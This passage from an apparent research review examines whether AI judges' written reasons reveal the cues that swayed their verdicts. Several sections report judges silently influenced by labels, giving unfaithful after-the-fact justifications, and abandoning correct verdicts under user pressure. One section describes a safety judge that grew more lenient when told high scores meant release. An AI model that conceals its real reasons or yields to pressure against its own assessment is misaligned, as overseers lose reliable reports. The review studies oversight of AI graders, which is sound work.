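A date is arguably relevant to a factual answer. An explanation of genetics from 1950 probably is out of date, so a judge that is told the answer's age can reasonably take it into account. This may be why Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B often mentioned the date of factual answers (57% and 46% of the time) but hardly ever mentioned the date of stories. Nisbett and Wilson likewise expected people to report plausible influences more accurately. But the other four judges never mentioned the date of a factual answer, although it affected their verdicts too.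 And the date of a story is still an irrelevant cue, because it does not affect how well the story is written.

The wording of the request also matters. The prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which invites a list of the response's merits. A judge could follow that instruction and still leave out the label. The low rates therefore show what an operator would see after an ordinary justification request, not what the judge would answer if asked whether the date had affected it.

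### Mentions as a screen

An operator who flagged every verdict whose reasons mentioned an author or a date would have caught none of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku verdicts that the dates had changed.

The screen might do better with Qwen3-235B, but the published figures don't show whether it would. The 57% acknowledgement rate covers all reasons, including those for verdicts that the label did not affect, so it is not the share of affected verdicts that the screen would flag. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers but showed almost no overall preference for either label, which suggests that many flags would be false alarms. A reason can also mention a label without admitting that it decided the verdict.

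In *The Silent Judge*, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged the irrelevant cues in any condition. Gemini's largest shift was 22 points, in favour of stories labelled "human" over those labelled "language model". The study is weaker evidence than a separate replication would be, because its date shifts for GPT-4o (30 and 16 points) are identical to those in the later paper and probably come from the same runs.

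### Five label conditions

Swapping labels cannot reveal what the judge would have done with no label at all. Tapwal and colleagues include that comparison. They call a judge cue-invariant if it meets two conditions:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

As in their condition for faithfulness, X stands for the texts, r for the ranking and e for the explanation. C is the cue, and φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it praises precision. The first equation requires the probability of each ranking to be the same with or without the cue. The second requires the same of the average value of φ. A judge can pass the first test and fail the second if it gives the same rankings but defends them differently when it sees the cue.

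Judges compared two summaries of a document under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | "LLM" on summary 1 and "TradML" (a traditional summarising program) on summary 2 |
| Flip | The same labels the other way round |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | The Flip labels, then the Truth labels once the judge has given a verdict |

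In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality, and even the "Truth" labels were arbitrary. The five judges were Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr, all small and now dated models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

With a plain prompt, the labels had a large effect. Mistral chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 pairs without labels, and in all 1,000 under each of Truth, Flip and Placebo. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their content, because if Mistral had favoured the "LLM" label, moving it to summary 2 should have shifted Mistral's choices there too. Comparing only Truth and Flip would not have revealed this effect, since Mistral's selection rates were the same under both.

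After the researchers revealed the "true" labels, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected. A follow-up message that repeated the first set of labels would have shown how often the judges change their verdicts without a correction.

### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

For pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without misleading labels, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much its explanation had changed. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

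drift = (1 − cos) / 2,

where cos, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, is 1 for texts with the same meaning, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Drift therefore runs from 0 to 1. The judges averaged 0.75–0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting.

These figures are hard to believe. By the formula, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have nearly opposite meanings. In another test, the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text, and the drift was only 0.14–0.18 even though the text itself had changed. The paper may have calculated or reported the larger figures incorrectly. The explanations probably changed, but the size of the change is unknown.

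Another measure tested whether explanations leaned towards the label even when the verdict had not changed. A program compared each explanation with descriptions of the two labels and recorded which it resembled more. Mistral had the highest score, about 0.43. An even split would give 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the labels influenced the explanations.

Even a large drift would be of little use for screening, because an operator who can run the judge without the label does not need to look for signs of the label's influence in the reasons.

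### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, that makes the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note has to quote or point to a passage that supports it.
2. The notes are then fixed. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
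3. The scores are added up to rank the summaries, and the judge justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

The table shows the verdicts of Gemma 2 on 1,000 pairs.

| Condition | Plain prompt: summary 1 / summary 2 / tie | Proof-Before-Preference: summary 1 / summary 2 / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 / 0 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Truth | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flip | 800 / 200 / 0 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
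| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

With the new procedure, the labels made almost no difference. The other four judges followed the same pattern, and the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%.

The improvement consists mostly of ties. The plain prompt also allowed ties, but no judge ever returned one. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs. Two people checked a sample of 100, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. But a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly cue-invariant and still useless. The results don't show how often Proof-Before-Preference finds the better summary when one is clearly better, which an operator would want to know before adopting it.

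It is also unclear which part of the procedure helps. A prompt that listed the four criteria without fixing any notes did worse than the plain prompt in some tests. Padding one summary raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 9–14 points with the list of criteria, by 4–11 with the plain prompt and by at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. As printed, however, the criteria prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judge had no written notes to draw on. Some of Proof-Before-Preference's advantage may come from putting the evidence first, which also helped the judges of chip-design code in Mahmud's study.

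An operator who knows that labels sway a judge can delete them. Fixed notes would be worth the extra work only for cues that nobody can remove, such as length or a confident tone. The padding test is therefore better evidence for the procedure than the label tests, though Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals for either.

### Hints in reasoning text

A one-sentence reason has little room for an admission. Reasoning text is much longer, so one might expect the cue to turn up there.

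*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a judge that labelled chatbot responses safe or unsafe mentioned an irrelevant cue in its reasoning. The cue was a sentence in the judge's instructions about what its scores would lead to, such as retraining the chatbot, shutting it down or releasing it to millions of users. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses without this sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences.

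That drop was the largest of many comparisons, and the researchers had predicted that the prospect of release would make judges stricter. Across three judges, 58 of 72 comparisons showed no change or fewer unsafe verdicts. This apparent tendency could come from the baseline, because each judge's three conditions share a single baseline run, and if that run happened to be strict, all three would look lenient. The finding that judges didn't mention the cue is more secure, at least for explicit mentions, since a keyword search can miss a paraphrase.

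Work on question answering has found the same omission. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards another answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a small model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning text did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. For two larger models, the figure was as low as 65% on one set of questions.

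Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless deny that such reasoning must be unfaithful. In their view, any explanation in words has to compress what happened inside the model, and one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. Their best evidence comes from transplanting the reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint, c the reasoning the model wrote for it, and c_h the reasoning it wrote when it saw the hint. With p as the probability of the hinted answer, they estimated

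indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

Both terms of the comparison used the question without the hint, and only reasoning that did not mention the hint. The transplanted reasoning still made the hinted answer more likely. The hint had therefore changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the answer, so the reasoning was not merely a justification added afterwards.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once about 90% of the time, while two other small models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference to how often the small models mentioned hints in metadata or black squares beside an answer. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that some omissions are due to limited space and others to real unfaithfulness. But chance alone would produce the same pattern. If a model mentions a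 hint in 10% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. If it mentions the hint in only 0.1% of attempts, that chance is 1.6%, so the extra attempts make little visible difference.

The argument from transplanted reasoning is stronger, but it gives the operator of an AI judge little reassurance. It applies to reasoning written before the answer. In the label-swapping experiments, the judge gave its reason after the verdict, so the reason could not have carried the label's influence. Even if a judge reasons first, a label could bias the whole argument without being mentioned in it. The reasoning would then help cause the verdict, but a reviewer would see no sign that the label mattered.

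### Asking the model directly

Perhaps models leave out a cue because nobody asks about it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They had models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the lists nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning text to the effect that it should avoid Einstein, and asked the model why its list had left him out.

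The inserted sentence gave either a plausible reason (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). The table shows how often the models gave the inserted reason as their own.

| Model | Plausible ground | Extreme ground |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models did not disclose the inserted reason, they often gave a different one, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. After a plausible insertion, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained the expected name. The average disclosure rates seem to include such lists, so DeepSeek-R1's rate among lists that had changed may be higher than 35%.

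A direct question can thus reveal an influence that a judge would otherwise leave out, but the answer depends heavily on the model and on how respectable the influence is. This is a problem for checking graders, because a judge might readily report that it preferred the more recent answer but omit an influence that would embarrass its developer. Qwen3-235B's frequent mentions of ethnicity do not fit this pattern, so respectability can't fully explain which influences judges report.

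All these experiments also require the researcher to know the cue in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding unknown cues. It tests many candidate factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and reports those that shift the decisions significantly without appearing in the reasoning text. The method detects bias from the changed decisions and uses the reasoning only to check whether each bias is mentioned there.

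### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges might behave differently from the older ones in the label experiments. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the older Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database. They could see everything the agent had done and run their own checks, for example by querying the database.

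The cue was a false note in the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a conclusion. That conclusion was always the opposite of the judge's usual verdict. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

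Unlike the date and author labels, this cue sometimes appeared openly in the reasons, where a reviewer could easily see it. In one case, the agent had moved 200 customer records correctly, work that Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 would normally pass. The judge confirmed that all 200 records were in place but still failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

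Other reasons were less candid. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then speculated that a hidden test would look in a different folder. Another found that all 21 files had been moved, but called some placements "debatable" and marked the requirement as unmet. A reviewer could expose the flaw in the first reason by checking the folder, but the second reason is a matter of opinion. Nothing in the quoted reasons points to the expert's note.

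Brown and colleagues had a panel of three AI models classify the overturned verdicts. The panel attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's and 75% of Opus 4.7's to over-trust, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it to agree with the note. Screening the reasons might catch these cases, because the correct finding should still appear there and contradict the verdict. However, the main results give only the types of failure, not how often the reasons cited the note.

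One remedy they tested on Sonnet 4.6 comes close to such a screen. A second review read each decision to fail an agent and reversed it if the judge had not cited a specific observed failure. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. The review missed some of these because it did not examine decisions to pass an agent, and a judge can always cite a specific failure that is trivial or invented. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every criterion also lowered the figure only to 16%. Proof-Before-Preference seemed to achieve a far larger reduction, though it used a different procedure and different tasks.

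The most effective remedy, which did not involve reasons, was a single line telling the judge to distrust earlier reviews and reach its own conclusion. It cut the figure to 5%. However, the note was right whenever the judge's usual verdict was wrong, and the line also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the line knowing which kind of cue they would test, so it would probably work less well against one that the operator had not foreseen.

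## Swapped-verdict experiments on people and AI judges

In a swapped-verdict experiment, researchers wait until a person or AI judge has chosen between two options, then tell the judge it chose the other one and ask why. They want to see whether the answer is as convincing as a defence of the real verdict. The label experiments instead changed what the judge saw before it gave a verdict.

### Choice blindness

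Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the picture they had chosen and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and for three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead.

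The researchers left out two people who had seen how the trick worked. The others noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and two dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would spot such a swap.

Raters compared reasons given after a swap with reasons given for real choices, without knowing which were which. The two sets were similar in length, detail, emotion and confidence. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those reasons, so a reviewer who looked for this sign would have missed nearly all the swaps.

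Some participants named a feature that only the swapped picture had, so it cannot have been why they chose the original. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually make up their reasons, even for real choices. The similarity between the reasons given for real and swapped choices doesn't establish that, since someone could report a real reason accurately and invent another in the same style.

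### Annotators who got the wrong response back

Wu repeated the swap with the kind of work that supplies training data for reward models. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and had to justify ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

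Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed or at least unchallenged. The published confidence interval, 86.2% to 94.2%, is probably too narrow because it treats the trials as independent, but 11 people made all 18 objections. When participants did not object, their reasons were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time.

AI raters then compared each reason with both responses to see which one it described, and a manual check followed.

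| What the reason does | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| Describes the swapped response | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped response had one |
| Fits either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

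Only 21% of the reasons clearly defended the wrong response, so the 91% figure does not show that nearly everyone did so. One of these reasons came from a participant who had chosen a response linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page instead showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this claim as specific and accurate.

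### What the reasons offer a detector

Reasons that describe the original choice are useful for screening because they don't fit the swapped verdict. A program that had both responses could look for this mismatch. If it caught every such reason and every open objection, it would flag 87 of the 200 swaps (43.5%). It would miss the other 113, where the reason was generic or fitted the swapped response.

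We don't know how many false alarms this check would raise, because Wu sorted only the reasons from swapped trials. Someone explaining a genuine choice may well mention the faults of the rejected response, and a crude program could wrongly flag that as a mismatch. The sorting was not clear-cut either. When three more AI raters reviewed the reasons that seemed to describe the swapped response, they moved 13 of them to another class.

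Such a detector would also catch recording errors rather than poor judgements. A participant who describes the original choice has read it and remembered something about it, which is a good sign. The mismatch shows that the record is wrong, as it would be after a misclick or if a program mixed up answers A and B. These errors are worth catching, and they can occur with AI judges too. But the detector would miss a judge that picks an answer for its length and then praises it, because the reasons would match the verdict.

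### How far the human result goes

Participants saw only the swapped response on the justification page, with no A or B label. They could not look back at the pair, so anyone who suspected a mistake had to rely on memory. Many annotation sites keep both responses on screen, which would presumably make a swap easier to notice.

Nine participants noticed the swap without objecting and described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who had objected, they make up 40% of the 50 participants. That sample is too small to show much about which people are more likely to notice, and professional annotators may behave differently.

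Participants may have had only weak preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A person who barely preferred one response has little reason to object when the other is presented as their choice. Much annotation work involves such weak preferences, but if they explain the result, it is less informative about verdicts on work that is clearly good or bad.

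People who defend a swapped verdict have not necessarily judged carelessly. A participant could read both responses closely, choose sensibly, and still miss the swap a moment later. The experiment shows that people can write ordinary-looking reasons for a choice they did not make, but it doesn't measure whether people who judged carelessly write different reasons from those who judged well.

### AI judges told that they had chosen the other response

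For the AI version, Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each judge chose a response and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu congratulated the judge on preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. The judge's first answer stayed in the conversation, so the judge could check the claim.

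Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the claim 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, it had chosen response B for steering the discussion towards practical steps and had called response A unhelpful. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent, with no sign that it had first argued for B.

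Wu then had the judges give a label without reasons in their first answer. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rise in acceptance was statistically significant for four of the fifteen judges. Six corrected the claim almost every time with or without their earlier reasons, and one accepted it less often without them. In the abstract, Wu nevertheless writes that removing the earlier reasoning made blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%", as if this were true of AI judges in general. The abstract also attributes the corrections to shallow text matching, but in the body of the paper Wu concludes that some models go back to the original responses.

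"Blindness" may not be the right word for what DeepSeek-R1 did. Its label was still in the conversation and contradicted the user's claim. The model may have failed to use the label, or it may have gone along with the user, and the acceptance rate can't distinguish between the two.

The earlier reasons could matter because a model has no other lasting record of why it chose. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related experiment that told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The instruction alone created no hidden choice, and the model's later answers were spread across all ten. Once a choice was written in the conversation, the model's explanations matched it. When the researchers wrote both a choice and a reason there beforehand, the model gave that reason. A judge that has returned only a label is better off than that model because it can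 reread the work, but it has to work out its reasons from scratch.

Judges were more likely to accept the false claim when their original verdict disagreed with the human label. If that held up on verdicts with reliable answers, an operator could screen a judge's verdicts by misreporting them to the judge and reviewing the ones it failed to defend. The human labels here are a weak standard, because the dataset's own researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time. Nine of the judges also almost never accepted the claim, so this method would flag almost none of their verdicts.

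### Judges under pressure

In another condition, Wu reported the judge's verdict correctly but told the judge that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across thirteen judges. Wu excluded the other two judges because a coding error had combined this pressure with a false claim about their verdicts.

Judges that reliably corrected a mistake presented without pressure thus abandoned the same verdicts when someone disagreed. Some reversals may have been reasonable, since many of the pairs were close and the user's opinion is some evidence. But a reversal rate above 90% means the judges' own assessments had little influence on the outcome. This matters to a teacher who questions a grade to see whether the AI judge will stand by it, because a judge that nearly always gives in will reverse good grades as well as bad ones and give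 reasons for the new grades too.

### Wrong labels in training

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly swapping some of the preference labels in its training data. Wu measured the signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved with about 16% wrong labels in a model with 86 million parameters and 33% in one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels and by 4.5 points with 30%, so an operator who monitored accuracy might not notice the wrong labels.

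The smaller gap is less alarming than it sounds, because random errors should lower a model's confidence in its preferences without changing most of them, which is roughly what happened. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps did far more harm than random errors and nearly eliminated the signal.

This result is only loosely related to choice blindness. Participants in the human experiment clicked on their preferred response before the swap, and an ordinary annotation project would have stored that click. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how many labels are wrong in practice.

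### Asking for a defence of both verdicts

An operator can use the swap to test an AI judge without misreporting its verdict. In one conversation, the operator asks the judge to defend the verdict it gave, and in a separate one, to defend the opposite verdict on the same work. A person or program then compares the two defences, for instance by counting the points in each that are true and specific to the work. If the test works, a sound verdict will have a much better defence than its opposite, and two equally good defences will indicate that the verdict was poorly supported.

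The prompts should not say which verdict was the judge's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but only when the answer was its own. When the researchers credited the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

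Even with neutral prompts, the strength of the two defences depends largely on the work being judged. If two essays are nearly equal in quality, even the most careful judge will defend them about equally well. If one essay is plainly better, a judge that picked it for its length can still defend it well. GPT-4's verdicts on Japanese etiquette followed the order of the answers, and it gave a respectable defence of each answer. Comparing those defences would have flagged the verdict, but it might equally have flagged a careful choice between the same two answers.

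The clearest warning of a poor judgement would be a better defence of the verdict the judge did not give than of the one it gave. But an operator who has compared the two defences has in effect judged the work again, and running the judge a second time might catch as many errors with less effort.

Nobody seems to have tested whether comparing an AI judge's defence of its verdict with its defence of the opposite verdict can identify poor verdicts. Psychologists have tried a similar method on people to detect lies about opinions. *Detecting true and false opinions* (2010) introduced the method with seventeen interviewees, who argued for the view they claimed to hold and then against it. People have usually thought more about the reasons for their real opinions, so honest interviewees should argue noticeably better for their stated view than against it.

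In *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2026) tested 171 people on topics such as abortion and covid vaccination. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how plausible, personal and clear it was. Honest interviewees scored 1.39 points higher when arguing for their stated view than against it, and liars only 0.19 points higher. Individual scores varied so widely that, if they followed a bell curve, the best cut-off would classify only about 64% of people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. When interviewees weren't first shown a video of someone arguing for the same view, the difference between honest interviewees and liars was smaller and not statistically significant.

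Liars in that experiment hid firm opinions, but a careless rater may have no opinion. The method also relies on people finding it harder to argue for a view they have thought about less. A language model can argue fluently for either side, so its defences of its own verdict and the opposite one may be similar even when its verdict is sound.

### Verdicts that survive opposing reasons

The nearest test on AI judges comes from Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They don't compare the defences with each other. They check whether the judge's verdict survives them:

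1. For every possible rating, the judge writes an assessment on the assumption that this rating is correct.
2. The researchers put each assessment back into the prompt as if the judge had written it unasked, and record the probability of every rating.
3. They average these probabilities for each rating.
4. If exactly one rating has an average above a set threshold, and it is the one the judge originally chose, the verdict counts as low in uncertainty. All others count as high.

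With n possible ratings and p(i, j) as the probability of rating i after an assessment that favours rating j, the average is

u(i) = [p(i, 1) + … + p(i, n)] / n.

Suppose a judge passes an essay. The probability of "pass" is 0.95 after the assessment in favour of passing and 0.75 after the one in favour of failing, so the average is 0.85. This is above a threshold of 0.8, so the verdict stands. If the probability had dropped to 0.10 after the unfavourable assessment, the average would have been about 0.53, and an operator would send the essay for review.

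The table shows how often Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the three judges they tried, matched human ratings.

| Material | All verdicts | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 78% | 91% | 50% |
| Relevance and naturalness of AI outputs (Reliance Study) | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Responses rated from 1 to 5 (Feedback Collection) | 40% | 100% | 37% |
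| Answers rated from excellent to bad (FeedbackQA) | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| News summaries rated from 1 to 5 | 25% | 26% | 24% |

The method works well in the first row. The row's three percentages imply that about 32% of the verdicts had high uncertainty. In a batch of 1,000, the method would flag about 160 of the 220 wrong verdicts and about 160 of the 780 right ones, a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives a hit rate of roughly 72% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 63%, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

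The other rows are mostly less useful. On news summaries, the label made almost no difference. The perfect score on Feedback Collection covers fewer than 10% of the verdicts, so a reviewer would still have to check nearly all of them. Wagner and colleagues also tuned the threshold separately for each dataset and model, which tends to inflate the results.

The study also doesn't show that the written assessments are needed. Its baseline is the judge's overall accuracy, and the probabilities from a plain verdict-only prompt might have separated right from wrong verdicts just as well. That prompt would certainly take less computation. The method takes n + n² calls to the model for n possible verdicts, or 6 for a pass-or-fail verdict and 30 for a five-point scale, and *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes it as computationally expensive. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (2024)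 proposes a method for question answering that takes less computation. The model justifies each candidate answer, then estimates its confidence with all the justifications in a single prompt.

An operator could also have the judge list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which judges gave a one-sided verdict on a claim although the evidence was mixed. Most judges had usually listed the opposing evidence and then overridden it. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A reviewer could find such errors by comparing the list with the verdict. But a careful judge will also list some evidence against a correct verdict, and the paper's figures cover only faulty verdicts, so they don't show how often this check would flag a correct one.

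## Stated reasons compared with expert reasons and known outcomes

Wagner and colleagues tested a judge's verdicts against arguments the judge had written itself. An outside standard may be more informative, such as any reasons given by experts who judged the same work or, for judgements like forecasts, the eventual outcome.

### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how many of the experts' reasons an AI judge finds. (They are not the same team as Wang, Zhang and Choi, who studied the spread of judges' scores.) They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained their preferences. Coding, science and technology, general conversation and multilingual tasks each supplied 250. GPT-5 then split the experts' comments into separate points, leaving out duplicates,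 vague remarks and contradictory statements. It was instructed to keep only faults in the responses. The resulting checklists have three to seven points each, averaging 4.4.

The judge reads the same two responses, lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Only five reasons count, so a judge can't raise its score by writing a long list. Another language model compares these reasons with the experts' checklist and scores each match from 0 to 1. Vague remarks get 0, and each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one expert point. If s(i, j) is the match between expert point i and the judge's reason j, and the checklist has n points, then

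consistency = (highest total of s(i, j) over all one-to-one pairings) / n.

The judge's rationale consistency is the average of this figure over all comparisons.

In one example, the experts found three faults in a story, including that two characters shared the name Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the response "has a Hinata dragon". This earned 0.25 for the shared name and nothing for the other two faults, so its consistency was 0.25/3, or about 0.08.

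### Two judges of the same advertisements

A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three, labelled as under 100 characters. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred B. The table shows which of the experts' points each model found.

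| Expert point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name Tips | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Consistency | 0/4 | 3/4 |

o3-mini's reasons were about presentation. They included B's option labels and emoji as strengths, although the published version of the response has no emoji. They also credited B with addressing the limit in its heading, but did not cover whether either response kept to it. By contrast, o3's reasons correctly stated that at least two of A's slogans were 110–120 characters long.

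Even here, the experts' list depends on how they read the request. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters with their hashtags, but none does without them. A judge that didn't count the hashtags would have had a defensible reason for disagreeing with the experts.

### Results for 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, none newer than 2025. Most agreed with the experts' preferences about equally often, at roughly 76–82%, but their rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. Even the best models missed more than half of the reasons the experts had listed. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, despite similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash likewise had much lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro.

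The ranking of models seems fairly robust. The scores hardly changed when a different language model did the matching (R² = 0.983). Wang and colleagues also collected 207 creative-writing comparisons from other annotators, and the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85).

These checks use averages over hundreds of comparisons, and two models used for matching could have the same averages while disagreeing about individual verdicts. The matching also looks generous in places. In an example about a Python tool, the experts said that an option recommended by response A did not exist. A judge wrote that the option existed but did something else, and still got credit for finding the experts' point.

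Wang and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that deliberately behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, and their results provide no evidence of that. In this report's terms, o3-mini's judgement of the advertisements was probably just shallow.

### What a low score means

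Rationale consistency measures how closely a judge's reasons match the experts' reasons, but it doesn't show what caused the verdict. A judge could prefer a response for its length, list every fault in the other response, and still get a perfect score. The judges wrote their reasons before their verdicts, but a cue they never mentioned, like the labels in the earlier experiments, could still have influenced both.

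A judge can also get no credit for a valid reason. In another example, a user claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One of GPT-5's reasons as judge was that the user probably meant Douglas Hurd, one of Thatcher's ministers. An expert had also pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but that remark was left off the checklist because it was not a criticism of either response. GPT-5 therefore got no credit for the point, although its reasons covered all three points on the list. False reasons do not lower a judge's score unless they take up one of the five places.

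The paper also gives no human baseline, so it is hard to say whether 0.4 is low. Experts often notice different things. The checklist for the Thatcher example combines comments from three people, one of whom mentioned only the lack of evidence for a claim in the first response. That expert would have scored about 0.33, even though the checklist includes their own comment. If this is typical, the best AI judges may already match the experts' combined reasons about as well as a single expert does.

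Wang and colleagues do not report whether verdicts with low rationale consistency are more likely to be wrong, which an operator needs to know to use reasons for screening. Their comparison of o3 and o3-mini shows only that two judges with similar accuracy can give very different reasons. Like the coverage measure that Mikhailov and colleagues used, rationale consistency also requires human reasons for every item. This makes it more practical for choosing between judges on items that experts have already assessed, or for training a new judge, than for screening.

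### Training a judge on expert reasons

Wang and colleagues used the experts' reasons to train reward models that write reasons before their verdicts. For comparison, they trained the same models on verdicts alone. The combined method uses

reward = reason score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 if the judge agrees with the experts and 0 if it does not. A judge that reaches the wrong verdict scores 0 overall, however good its reasons are. The reason score depends on how many expert points the judge finds and how early it lists them. Each matching reason adds the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match, and the total is divided by the number of expert points. If there are four expert points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reason score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29.

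| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
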